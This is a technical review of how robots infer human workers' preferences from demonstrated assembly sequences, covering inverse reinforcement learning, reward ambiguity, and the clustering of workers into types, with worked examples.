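# Learning workers' preferences from demonstrated action sequences, so that robots act as their human partners want

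## What a preference is when a person and a robot share a task

Human-robot collaboration is the area of robotics concerned with people and robots working on the same job. Much of the research is about manual assembly, where the robot brings parts and tools and the person joins the parts. People often do the steps of the same job in different orders, and a helpful robot has to fit its actions to its partner's order. Researchers use "preference" to mean a person's tendency to choose some of the permitted orders over others. They try to learn preferences from demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of the actions people take to complete a task, and then turn what they learn into a rule for the robot's behaviour.

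In *Two-Stage Clustering of Human Preferences for Action Prediction in Assembly Tasks*, Nemlekar, Modi and colleagues (2021) had people build an IKEA bookcase in a laboratory without telling them where to start. The bookcase has 17 parts and 32 connections, and a builder can make those connections in more than 24! orders, a 24-digit number. The parts were stored away from the workspace, so someone had to fetch them. The researchers call the connecting steps primary actions, because the person must do them, and the fetching steps secondary actions, because a robot can take them over.

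Some participants attached all the shelves in a row, while others alternated between shelves and boards. Among those who attached the shelves in a row, some fastened every shelf on one side before turning to the other side, and others fastened both sides of each shelf before picking up the next. A robot that fetches parts has to adapt to these differences, because someone working on one side at a time needs another shelf after two connections, while someone fastening both sides needs one after four.

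If the robot works from the wrong order, it brings a shelf when the person wants a board. Nemlekar, Dhanaraj and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Learning of Human Preferences for Proactive Robot Assistance in Assembly Tasks*, describe a later experiment in which a real robot arm reached in advance towards the parts for the step it predicted. When the prediction was wrong, the person had to pick out the right parts on a screen, and the arm returned to its starting position before setting off again. It would have reached the right parts sooner if it had waited for the person to ask. In simulated households, Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, found that some prediction methods made more work for the user than they saved.

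Patel and Chernova call a robot reactive when it knows both the person's goal and how the person will pursue it, and proactive when it lacks one or both and must act on a prediction. In the bookcase example, the robot knows the goal but not how the builder will reach it.

### What shapes the order of the steps

A recorded action sequence reflects both the worker's preferences and the requirements of the task. In the model-airplane assembly in *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2021), workers have to insert a bolt before they can screw it down, so that part of the order doesn't reflect their preferences. They can choose whether to do the hard steps first or last.

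A worker's actions also depend on skill. A worker who wants to finish the heavy steps early may still overlook one and leave it until the end. A robot that treats this mistake as a preference will help the worker repeat it. Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, define expertise as the ability to make choices that serve one's own objective, and they estimate expertise and objective together. In their simulations, this gave errors about a hundred times smaller than estimation from wrong assumptions about the person's skill and wishes, though comparing against wrong assumptions favours their method.

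Habit is harder to separate from preference. In *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues (2014) observe that people develop a personal style in manual work even when parts of the task are well defined. A worker might keep to such a style for years without having chosen it, and might gladly drop it if someone pointed out a better way. The models in these studies have no separate term for habit, so they represent a settled routine and a considered choice in the same way.

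The laboratory studies partly avoid the difficulty by asking participants to plan their sequence beforehand. But the bookcase builders were told to work as fast as they could, and the people in the 2023 robot-arm experiment planned for the shortest completion time, so their "preferences" must include guesses about which order is quickest. An experienced assembler's recorded sequence would probably reflect more habit and fewer guesses, and a model fitted to planned sequences might not suit it.

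A preference in the strict sense is a choice that the task left open, that the person had the skill to make either way, and that reflects what the person would rather do. *LIBERO-PeRM* (2026), a benchmark for personalised robot manipulation, similarly defines preference as the relative desirability of alternatives. It applies the definition well beyond the order of steps, to choices such as keeping the robot's hand away from part of a table or setting a mug down with the handle facing outward. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (2020) separates task from person mathematically, with one score for the goal that all demonstrators share and another for each demonstrator's own strategy.

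Some personal differences fit none of these headings. In a painting task in *Multi-Cycle Spatio-Temporal Adaptation in Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), the robot learns over repeated rounds that its partner is left-handed and swaps the order of its own two mixing steps to keep out of the way. Left-handedness is hardly a preference, but a good schedule still has to account for it. The robot can make this swap only in the version of the task that leaves the mixing order open.

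### What "aligned" means here

Nikolaidis and colleagues want the robot's policy to be "aligned to the preference" of a new user, meaning that the robot does what its partner would like it to do. The preference covers the robot's actions as well as the person's own. In their drilling task, for instance, some people wanted the robot to drill each screw as soon as they had placed it, and others wanted it to wait until all the screws were in place.

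Acting as one partner prefers is a much narrower aim than acting well for everyone concerned. Nikolaidis and colleagues label the people who wanted the robot to drill immediately "efficient" and the others "safe". A robot aligned with an efficient partner drills while that partner is still placing screws nearby. Even if the partner approves, a safety officer or a colleague at the next bench might not. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) reviews work on this wider problem. That work shows that no single objective can satisfy all stakeholders when their objectives conflict.

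In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) object to preference matching even when there is only one person to please, because people's preferences change, depend on context and come from reasons that a score does not record. They propose that an AI system should instead follow norms that suit its role and that all relevant stakeholders have negotiated. However, they accept learned reward functions for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against each other. Fetching bookcase parts looks like such a task, so the objection is weaker here than it is for a general-purpose assistant. It becomes stronger when the robot's timing affects safety or the pace of someone else's work.

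Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that earlier research assumed, without testing it, that matching a person's preferences benefits that person. In their task, a robot advises a person at each site whether to spend time on protection against a possible threat. In simulation, a mismatch between the robot's and the person's priorities damaged trust only when the risk was high. Trust could also stay low when their priorities matched. When both were extremely cautious, a person who judged the robot's advice by its outcome still found it overcautious. In an experiment with real participants, adapting to the individual helped trust when the robot began without a good estimate of that person's priorities.

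People do not always prefer the fastest way of working. Arreghini, Iani and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration*, had 18 people build a coloured brick tower from memory, once alone, once with a robot that helped on request and once with a robot that helped unasked. They were fastest alone, yet 67% liked the unasked help best. Most of the others preferred to ask, because they wanted more control. A hidden operator steered the robot, so the study compared styles of help and did not test a learning method. It shows that a person can have a preference about whether to be helped at all, which a model of step order leaves out. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) notes, from earlier studies of physical assistance, that fully autonomous help can make users feel they have lost some of their agency.

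### The basic tools, with a three-step job

Suppose a worker has to insert a bolt, tighten it and fit a heavy wing. The bolt must be inserted before it is tightened, so the steps can be done in three orders. A state describes how far the job has got. In this example a list of the finished steps is enough, and there are six possible states. An action is a step that moves the job from one state to another. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or the probability of each action, for every state. The worker follows a policy for what to do next, and the robot needs one for what to bring next.

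The usual assumption is that the worker's policy comes from a reward function, a formula that scores states or actions, and that the worker tries to collect as high a total as possible. In the airplane study Nemlekar and colleagues write it as a weighted sum:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + w₆φ₆(s)

Each φ is a feature, a measurable property of the latest step. Two of the six features record whether the step uses the same part or the same tool as the step before. The other four record physical and mental effort, each measured separately for early and late in the task. Late effort is the step's effort multiplied by the fraction of the task already complete, and early effort is the step's effort multiplied by the fraction remaining. The researchers also add the last two actions to the state, because a list of finished steps does not show which part the worker handled last. In this model, a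 worker's preference is the set of weights w, which differ from person to person.

In the three-step job, suppose the wing takes 3 units of effort and each bolt step takes 1, and progress is 0, ½ and 1 at the first, second and third steps. Two hypothetical workers both give a weight of 1 to keeping the same part. One also gives a weight of 1 to late effort, and the other gives that weight to early effort. All their other weights are zero.

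| Order | Same part | Late effort | Early effort | Score for heavy-last worker | Score for heavy-first worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, tighten, wing | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Bolt, wing, tighten | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Wing, bolt, tighten | 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |

The heavy-last worker does best with the first order and the heavy-first worker with the last. A robot has to work backwards from the order it observes to the weights. This is inverse reinforcement learning, and it rarely has a single answer, because many sets of weights fit the same order. Some tasks reveal nothing about the weights. Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, give the example of a map on which every traveller has to take the same path, whether they care more about saving time or saving money.

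The robot cannot observe the weights, so it keeps a belief, which assigns a probability to each possibility. Suppose the robot starts with 50% on each of the two workers, and each worker makes their favoured first move 90% of the time. The person then inserts the bolt. A heavy-last worker does this with a probability of 90% and the other worker with a probability of 10%, so the robot's belief in a heavy-last partner rises to 90%, and bringing the screwdriver is probably the right move. Nikolaidis and colleagues use this kind of belief over worker types, which are groups of people with similar action sequences. Their robot's policy depends on the belief, so the robot can hold back while the types are about equally likely.

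### Demonstrations and other sources of preference data

Demonstrations, corrections and comparisons are among the sources of information about a person's preferences. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues describe a common view of these sources, in which the person is choosing from a set of options, roughly in line with an objective. The sources differ in how much each choice reveals and how much effort it takes.

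A demonstration covers the whole job at once. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) treats it as informative but noisy, and follows it with pairwise comparisons, in which the person sees two robot motions and picks the better one. Comparisons can settle details that the demonstration left open, but they also interrupt the person. In an earlier test of this combination, *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019), users preferred the combined system to learning from demonstrations alone, but several complained that each question took about 45 seconds to generate, and one found it hard to tell what the questions were meant to find out.

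Ratings take little effort to collect and can supply the feature values. Participants in the 2023 robot-arm experiment, for example, rated each step for physical and mental effort. With physical corrections, the person pushes the robot towards a better motion and the program adjusts its weights accordingly. Nemlekar and colleagues warn in the 2023 paper that the person has to push the robot a lot if the starting estimate is poor.

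Spoken instructions are the most direct way to express a preference. In *Dynamic Human-Robot Role Allocation through Entropy-Based Monitoring and LLM Reasoning* (2026), people divided up a shared task with requests such as "Finish the left figure, I'll do the right one". Every resulting division of labour was different, and all but two participants preferred this arrangement to the alternative, citing a greater sense of control among their reasons. Patel and Chernova cite user studies in which people preferred having a robot learn their habits by watching to instructing it constantly. I think the two findings are compatible, because making an occasional request is a different burden from giving constant instructions.

 

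Observation is a practical way for robots to learn preferences in a workplace because people's ordinary work serves as the demonstration, and nobody has to stop to answer questions. *PARAssist* (2026) describes a robot that learned people's preferred sequences by observing them do their share of a joint task such as making pizza.

Turning work into usable data takes a lot of time and labour, however. Each bookcase session lasted about an hour, and two annotators then labelled the actions by hand from video. If a worker assembles a product only once, such as a custom satellite, a full demonstration would finish the job before the robot could help. In *Robots Predict Human Intention for Faster Builds*, Heramb Nemlekar asked Dawson (2023) to "imagine having to assemble an entire airplane" just to teach a robot.

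### Three kinds of generalisation

Because demonstrations are so hard to collect, their value depends on how well they generalize to other people and tasks. The bookcase study distinguishes two cases. In one, a new worker does a task that other people have already demonstrated. The robot has to match the new worker to a pattern found among those people, which works only if a few patterns cover nearly everyone. Researchers test this on people whose data they left out of training.

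In the other case, a worker whose preferences the robot has already learned moves to a different task. The weights have to carry over, and the features have to mean the same thing in both tasks. A person who leaves the heavy steps until last on a small model should also do so on a large one. Nemlekar and colleagues caution in the 2023 paper that fatigue and mental load can change a person's preferences between tasks, and that the new task may involve considerations, such as the size of the parts, that were absent from the old one.

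The hardest case is a worker the robot has never met doing a task nobody has demonstrated. The robot would need both patterns that hold across people and features that hold across tasks, and success with one does not establish that the two will work together. A model can classify new workers accurately on one bookcase by using patterns that apply only to shelves and boards. Another can use one person's preferences on a small assembly to predict their preferences on an airplane, but only because that person gave a demonstration first.

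## What theory says a sequence of actions can reveal

Another three-step job shows how inverse reinforcement learning infers a worker's weights from the order of steps, and the limits of what it can infer. The worker can do a light step on the wing (effort 1), a heavy step on the wing (effort 3) and a step on the tail (effort 2) in any order. An order scores p for each pair of consecutive steps on the same part, plus e times the sum of each step's effort times its progress, where progress is again 0, 0.5 and 1. The weights p and e are the worker's preference. The table gives the scores for two workers who both have e = 1.

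| Order | Same-part pairs | Late effort | Score with p = 1 | Score with p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light wing, heavy wing, tail | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Tail, light wing, heavy wing | 1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Heavy wing, light wing, tail | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Tail, heavy wing, light wing | 1 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 12.5 |
| Light wing, tail, heavy wing | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Heavy wing, tail, light wing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

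Both workers do best by completing the wing steps one after the other, starting with the light one, and neither minds whether the tail comes before or after them.

### Matching feature counts

The feature counts of an order are the totals of each feature over its steps. For "light wing, heavy wing, tail" the counts are 1 and 3.5. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, built a learning method on such counts. Their motivating example was driving. They could drive competently but did not trust themselves to write a reward function for driving well.

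Since the score is a weighted sum of features, the average score of a policy π is its average counts μ(π) multiplied by the weights. Write μ_E for the worker's own average counts. The two scores then obey

|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖

If a policy's counts differ from the worker's by at most ε, its score differs from the worker's by at most ε, for any weights of length at most 1. A policy can therefore be about as good as the worker's, by the worker's own standard, even if no one learns the weights that define that standard.

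The search for such a policy starts with a list containing one arbitrary policy. At each step, the program finds the weights under which the worker outperforms every policy on the list by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights and adds it to the list. It stops when that margin falls below ε.

Suppose the worker shows "light wing, heavy wing, tail" and the program starts from "heavy wing, tail, light wing", which has counts of 0 and 2. The worker's order leads by 1 on the first count and by 1.5 on the second, so weights in that proportion give the widest margin, with p at about 0.67 when e = 1. The best order for these weights has the same counts as the worker's, so the search ends. If the program starts from "heavy wing, light wing, tail", it needs one more round and ends at p = 1.5. Both runs match the worker's counts exactly but end with different weights. Abbeel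 and Ng say that their guarantee depends on matching the counts, not on recovering the true reward.

They also calculated how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a good match. For six features, a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible total and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 6,600. This is the worst case, and ordinary tasks may need far fewer, but a worker who builds something once provides only one demonstration.

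### Maximum-entropy inference

People don't always take their best order. If a worker sometimes separates the wing steps, a program has to mix several policies to match the average counts, and many different mixtures will do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the probability distribution that matches the counts and is otherwise as even as possible, which is what maximum entropy means here. An order ζ with counts f(ζ) then has the probability

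P(ζ) = exp(w·f(ζ)) / Z(w)

where Z(w) adds up exp(w·f) over all possible orders so that the probabilities sum to 1. Orders with equal scores are equally likely, and each extra point makes an order about 2.7 times as likely. The worker with p = 1 and e = 1 takes each of the two best orders 29% of the time and separates the wing steps about 20% of the time. The worker with p = 10 takes each of the best orders 37% of the time and almost never separates the wing steps.

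To learn the weights, the program raises the probability of the orders it has observed. The gradient of the average log-likelihood, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

∇L(w) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

Here f̃ is the average of the observed counts, and the sum is the average that the current weights predict. If the worker shows "light wing, heavy wing, tail" and the current guess is p = 1 and e = 1, the observed counts are 1 and 3.5 and the predicted counts are 0.80 and 3.34, so both weights should go up. When the two averages agree, the gradient is zero, so this method also ends by matching counts.

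If the only demonstration is a single best order, the weights never converge, because larger weights always fit slightly better. Ziebart and colleagues note that allowing for uncertainty in the observed counts amounts to penalizing large weights. For long jobs, which have too many possible orders to list, they work backwards from the end to sum over the ways of finishing from each state, then forwards to find how often the person would reach each state.

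The formula does distinguish slightly between the two workers. A robot that initially considered p = 1 and p = 10 equally likely would raise the probability of p = 10 to 56% after one demonstration. That shift comes entirely from the assumption about how often people stray from their best order. Many repetitions would reveal the difference, since only the worker with p = 1 would sometimes separate the wing steps.

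Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They trained the model on a fifth of the trips. On 53% of the remaining trips, its predicted route covered at least 90% of the real one, compared with 43% for a model that assumed drivers took the fastest route and 51% for the best rival learning method. Because they divided the data by trip, the same drivers could appear in both the training and test sets, so the test didn't measure how well the weights would predict the routes of a driver outside the group.

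They also fitted one set of weights to all the drivers, which is risky when people disagree. In the three-step job, suppose half the workers do the light wing step first and half do the heavy one first, and all keep the wing steps together. Their average late effort is 3.0, and the formula matches this with e = 0. These weights describe a worker who is indifferent to effort, although nobody in the group is. This is a good reason to sort people into types before fitting weights.

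Economists independently arrived at closely related formulas. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) explains that people in the economists' models always pick their best option, but they respond to things the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers get the same choice probabilities by adding a reward for randomness. A worker who leaves the wing early might have noticed a damaged bolt or might just be inconsistent, and the formula gives the same probability in either case.

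### Why one demonstration fits many preferences

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described the set of all reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. They found that this set is large and called the problem degeneracy. In his lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives the condition that a reward has to meet: in every state, the chosen action must lead to at least as much expected future value as any other. A reward of zero everywhere meets this condition, because every action then leads to the same value. As a heuristic remedy, Ng and Russell proposed picking the reward that most separates the observed behaviour from the alternatives.

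Doubling all the weights also leaves the best order unchanged, but this is harmless because the person's priorities stay the same. The harmful ambiguity arises when weights that express different priorities give the same best order in the task. A behavioural equivalence class is the set of all weights that produce the same demonstrations in a given task. In their work on selecting source tasks, Nemlekar and colleagues define it through feature counts, so that two sets of weights belong to the same class if their best demonstrations have the same average counts. In the three-step job with e = 1, every p above 0.5 belongs to one class, which includes the workers with p = 1 and p = 10.

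The same two workers now build a bigger model, with wing efforts of 1 and 9 and a tail effort of 5. Keeping the wing steps together earns at most p + 9.5, while doing the light wing step first, the tail step next and the heavy wing step last earns 11.5.

| Worker | Best score with wing steps together | Best score with wing steps apart | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 10.5 | 11.5 | Apart |
| p = 10 | 19.5 | 11.5 | Together |

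The boundary between the classes has moved from p = 0.5 to p = 2. A robot that saw one demonstration on the small model could not tell these workers apart, so on the big model it will bring one of them the wrong part. The two runs of Abbeel and Ng's method ended at p = 0.67 and p = 1.5, both below 2, so both would predict separated wing steps, which is wrong for the worker with p = 10.

Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, extend the definition to other kinds of feedback. When a person chooses one option over another, the chosen option must score at least as high, which rules out the weights on one side of a plane. The weights that remain after all the choices form the equivalence class. They prove that unlimited feedback in one task can still leave weights that a second task would rule out, when the second task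 offers trade-offs that the first does not. For example, if every step in a job takes the same effort, watching the worker cannot show what they think about heavy steps.

Even full knowledge of how often the person takes each action leaves some of the reward undetermined. Let Φ be any function of the state, and change the reward for each step to

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + Φ(s) − β E[Φ(s′)]

where s′ is the next state and β discounts the future. In an assembly job without discounting, β is 1 and the added terms cancel from one step to the next. Only the values for the first and last states remain, and these are the same for every order, so no choice changes. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the theorem that behaviour identifies a reward for state-action pairs only up to such changes, however rich the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and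 Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the reason: choices depend only on the differences between the actions available in a state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite lists of states to very general state and action spaces, and adds that rewards for situations the person never reaches are also free to vary.

These theorems allow any reward function. Restricting the reward to a weighted sum of six known features leaves much less ambiguity, because few changes of this kind are weighted sums of the same features. For assembly, the bigger limit is probably that the demonstrated job did not offer the choices that would reveal a worker's preferences.

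### Preferences and planning errors

So far both workers have planned the whole job. Suppose instead that the worker with p = 1 looks only one step ahead, and on the big model happens to start with the light wing step. The heavy wing step would now bring 5.5 points (1 for staying on the wing and 4.5 for late effort), while the tail would bring 2.5. So the worker does the heavy wing step, finishes with the tail and ends with 10.5 points instead of 11.5. A worker with p = 10 who plans perfectly could produce the same sequence. If a robot offered the tail part after the first step, the short-sighted worker might be glad of it, but the worker with p = 10 would have to send it back.

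Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a planner that turns the reward into behaviour, biases included. They show that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The worker who keeps the wing steps together may like staying on one part, may care about nothing and act from a fixed routine, or may hate staying on one part and be perfectly bad at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot show which explanation is right.

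We can't settle the matter by choosing the simplest theory, as we usually would when several fit the data equally well. If we flip the sign of both the reward and the planner, the behaviour stays the same and the description is hardly any longer. The "fixed routine" explanation is close to the shortest possible, because it needs little beyond a description of the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that any explanation we would find sensible is longer than the fixed routine one, because it has to spell out a person's biases in detail.

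They don't think the problem is hopeless, because people judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. They conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that a learning program needs some of these assumptions too. In assembly, it seems safe to assume that no worker is deliberately acting against their own preferences. Short-sighted planning is harder to rule out. A well-chosen job can distinguish a short-sighted worker from a careful one, but only if someone has thought to include short-sightedness among the program's hypotheses. For example, with wing efforts of 1 and 3 and a tail effort of 9, the short-sighted worker would go from the light wing step to the tail, while the careful worker with p = 10 would stay on the wing.

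The maximum-entropy formula includes an assumption of this kind, that people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that human errors are often systematic, and that repeated errors, such as always overlooking the same heavy step, make this kind of inference inaccurate.

In the worst case, a very mild error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward, though the consequences for action can be less severe. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that if the demonstrator is less rational than their model assumes, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the demonstrator's shortfall. These guarantees concern how well the learned reward performs in other environments, and a reward can be wrong in ways that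 those environments never reveal. By this measure, a worker's slight carelessness would do limited harm, but the bound guarantees little for someone who plans badly throughout.

### Ways to narrow the answer

Watching the same person do different jobs helps reduce the ambiguity of weights. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) found in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that a reward can be recovered from somewhat random behaviour if it is demonstrated in sufficiently different environments. As few as two can be enough. Demonstrations by someone who discounts the future at two different rates can also work, though this would be hard to arrange in a workshop. Villin and colleagues ask how to choose the environments. Their program tries every available environment to get a rough estimate, then requests demonstrations wherever the remaining uncertainty matters most. It learned an equally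 transferable reward from as little as a fifth of the demonstrations needed by the methods they compared it with.

Larian and colleagues also choose environments for the trade-offs they expose. They generated 50 small grid worlds and tested the learned weights on 10 held-out ones. With well-chosen environments and feedback, the resulting behaviour matched the best possible, while feedback spread evenly at random left substantial losses. In these simulations, however, a teacher who knew the true weights picked the examples, which a worker doing the job doesn't do. Here too, only environments were held out. Both studies assume that one reward function lies behind all the demonstrations, so they do not address a new person with different weights.

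Stronger assumptions about the form of a preference can also narrow the possibilities. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with a formula for every reward that fits the behaviour, then narrows the set by assuming sparsity and low rank, which favour rewards with simple structure. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) assume that a person's priorities stay fixed while circumstances change how much each feature matters. For example, someone who values safety over speed still does when the stove is cold, but the robot's distance from the stove no longer matters. With simulated users, the method based on this assumption matched the accuracy of competing methods with a tenth of the questions. In a user study, 12 people could teach the system their own preferences.

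Such assumptions reduce the amount of data needed only if they are roughly right. If a worker picks whichever part is nearest and the model has no feature for distance, the learner will fit the pattern by adjusting the weights on effort, and those weights may be wrong for jobs where the parts lie elsewhere. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss stays small when the missing part of the reward is small, but we cannot tell from a demonstration how much is missing.

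A robot can also ask the worker to choose between two sequences. In the small three-step job, these could be "heavy wing, light wing, tail" and "light wing, tail, heavy wing". Neither is anyone's favourite, so a worker who plans well would demonstrate neither, and the robot could not learn from a demonstration which of the two the worker prefers. The worker with p = 1 prefers the second (4 points against 3.5) and the worker with p = 10 prefers the first (12.5 against 4), so this question distinguishes two workers whom the demonstration could not. Some ambiguity remains, because a worker with p = 1.7 would answer like the worker with p = 10 but still separate the wing steps on the big model.

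Larian and colleagues find the same pattern more generally. With five pieces of feedback of a single type, demonstrations narrowed the weights most, since each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more than demonstrations did, because comparisons can rank orders that nobody would choose to demonstrate. This supports following a demonstration with comparisons. However, a worker who misjudges which order is tiring during a demonstration may make the same mistake when asked to compare orders.

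### Settling for correct prediction

A robot that fetches parts may not need the true weights. Nemlekar and colleagues argue that the learned weights only have to produce the same actions as the true ones in the job where the robot will help. In their map example, a traveller gives time a weight of 0.8 and money a weight of 0.2. The traveller's demonstration fits weights of 0.8 and 0.9 equally well. Those weights overstate the concern for money, but they lead to the same path as the true ones on the map where they will be used. Nemlekar and colleagues use the same argument to justify choosing short source tasks.

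Large applications also tend to be judged by the resulting decisions. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, whose recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. The model can be useful even if some parameters don't describe anything a driver cares about. Economists have reason to want more, because they use inferred preferences to predict what people would do under unprecedented conditions. Rawat and Rust give the example of a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars, which had hardly varied in the past. A similar problem arises when a factory introduces a new product, because the equivalence class of the old job may no longer be enough to predict what workers would do.

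Predicting a worker's actions also does not correct the worker's mistakes, so a robot that predicts the short-sighted worker perfectly will bring the heavy wing part straight after the light one.

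## A laboratory experiment that sorted workers into types

In *Efficient Model Learning from Joint-Action Demonstrations for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks*, Nikolaidis, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2015) sorted people into types before learning what each type wanted from an industrial robot that shared their job. They did this to avoid averaging the preferences of people who disagree. The paper won the Best Enabling Technology Award at that year's ACM/IEEE conference on human-robot interaction. Nemlekar and colleagues name it as the closest forerunner of their bookcase study.

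Members of the group had previously used cross-training, in which a person and a robot swap roles in a virtual version of the task so that the robot can learn a separate model of each partner. In *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) explain that they looked for an alternative because a complex task needs many rounds of cross-training, which can be tedious. In pilot studies, people followed only a few "dominant" strategies even when a very large number of sequences would have completed the task. If that holds generally, a robot can learn the strategies in advance and only has to match each new worker to one of them.

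### Sorting the sequences

The method starts from sequences in which human and robot actions alternate. Demonstrators choose the robot's actions as well as their own, so each sequence records how they want their partner to behave. In the drilling task from the 2014 preprint, for example, the robot can drill or wait after the person places a screw.

Nikolaidis and colleagues represent each type by a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities that one action follows another. As an invented example, suppose that after a screw is placed, the robot drills with probability 0.9 in the "efficient" table and 0.3 in the "safe" table, and otherwise waits. A demonstrator has the robot wait after each of the first two screws and drill after the third. These responses have a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 under the efficient table and 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147 under the safe table, so the sequence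 is assigned to the safe type.

At the start, the program has no such tables. It fills k tables with random probabilities and then alternates between two steps, a procedure called hard expectation-maximisation. In the expectation step, it assigns each sequence x, of length l, to the type whose table θ makes the sequence most probable:

z = argmax over types of θ(x₂ | x₁) × θ(x₃ | x₂) × … × θ(x_l | x_(l−1))

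In the maximisation step, it recalculates each table by counting the transitions in the sequences now assigned to it:

θ(b | a) = number of times b follows a / number of times any action follows a

If the safe type now contains four sequences of three screws each, and the robot waited after eight of those twelve placements, the probability of waiting becomes 67%. Some sequences may fit a different table after this change, so the program repeats both steps until no sequence changes type. The procedure is "hard" because each sequence belongs entirely to one type, even when two tables fit it almost equally well.

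In these tables, the probability of each action depends only on the action just before it. If the person places a screw at every turn, a table gives "wait, wait, drill" and "drill, wait, wait" the same probability, although these robot responses would suit different workers. The counting rule also gives a probability of zero to any transition that nobody in the group has made. Under the formula as published, one such transition would rule out a type even if it fit the rest of the sequence perfectly.

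The researchers also had to choose k, the number of types. In the 2015 study, they measured how spread out the sequences were within their groups for a range of values of k, and stopped adding groups when another one no longer reduced the spread by much. In the preprint, Nikolaidis and colleagues had used the Bayesian information criterion, which subtracts a penalty for complexity from the log-likelihood. With 54 sequences and, say, four possible actions, each extra type adds about 24 to the penalty, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than that. They tried every k from 2 to 10, with 20 random starts for each, because the procedure often settles on a grouping that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

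The random starts can greatly affect the grouping. Kausik, Tan and Tewari (2022), in *Learning Mixtures of Markov Chains and MDPs*, tested the procedure on simulated sequences from two decision processes in a grid world. With random starts, it grouped 73.2% of the sequences correctly on average. Their own method, which first estimates how far apart the sequences are and uses expectation-maximisation only to refine the groups, reached 96.6%.

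Short sequences limit how accurately any method can identify a worker's type. A theorem in *Variational Markov chain mixtures with automatic component selection* (2024) gives a minimum error rate that depends on how different the types' sequences are. For the invented drilling tables, with both types equally common, any method must misclassify at least 10% of people after one screw and at least 1.7% after three, and the actual error could be considerably higher. A robot that has to recognise its partner's type early in the job will therefore sometimes be wrong, however well it has learned the types.

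### A reward for each type

Once the groups are stable, the program uses Abbeel and Ng's feature matching to learn a reward function for each group, treating all the demonstrations in a group as the work of one expert. The reward function scores the robot's actions, given the state of the task and the partner's type.

Feature matching produces a list of policies, each with its own reward function and a share in a mixture. In 2015 the researchers kept the reward function of the policy with the largest share, whereas in the preprint they had averaged the weights over the second half of the search. The two methods can give different rewards for the same data. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee covers the mixture as a whole, so a robot that maximises a single reward from the mixture may match the demonstrators less closely.

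Pooling demonstrations within a group also brings back the averaging problem on a smaller scale. If half the safe workers want the robot to drill from left to right and the other half from right to left, their shared reward may favor neither direction.

### Treating the type as a hidden variable

The robot now has several reward functions and cannot observe which one its partner has. Nikolaidis and colleagues handle this with a mixed-observability Markov decision process. In a Markov decision process, the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action. "Mixed observability" means the robot can see only part of the state. In the box-finishing experiment, the visible part x is the position and tilt of a box, and the hidden part y is the partner's type.

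Ong, Png and colleagues introduced the form in *Planning under Uncertainty for Robotic Tasks with Mixed Observability* to make planning faster. One of their examples is an underwater vehicle with 12,500 combinations of position, depth and orientation. If the vehicle can observe none of these, its belief is a list of 12,500 probabilities. If it has accurate sensors for depth and orientation, it needs only 100 probabilities, one for each horizontal position. The reduction is proportionally larger in the box experiment, which has 726 visible states and four types. The robot there tracks four probabilities instead of 2,904.

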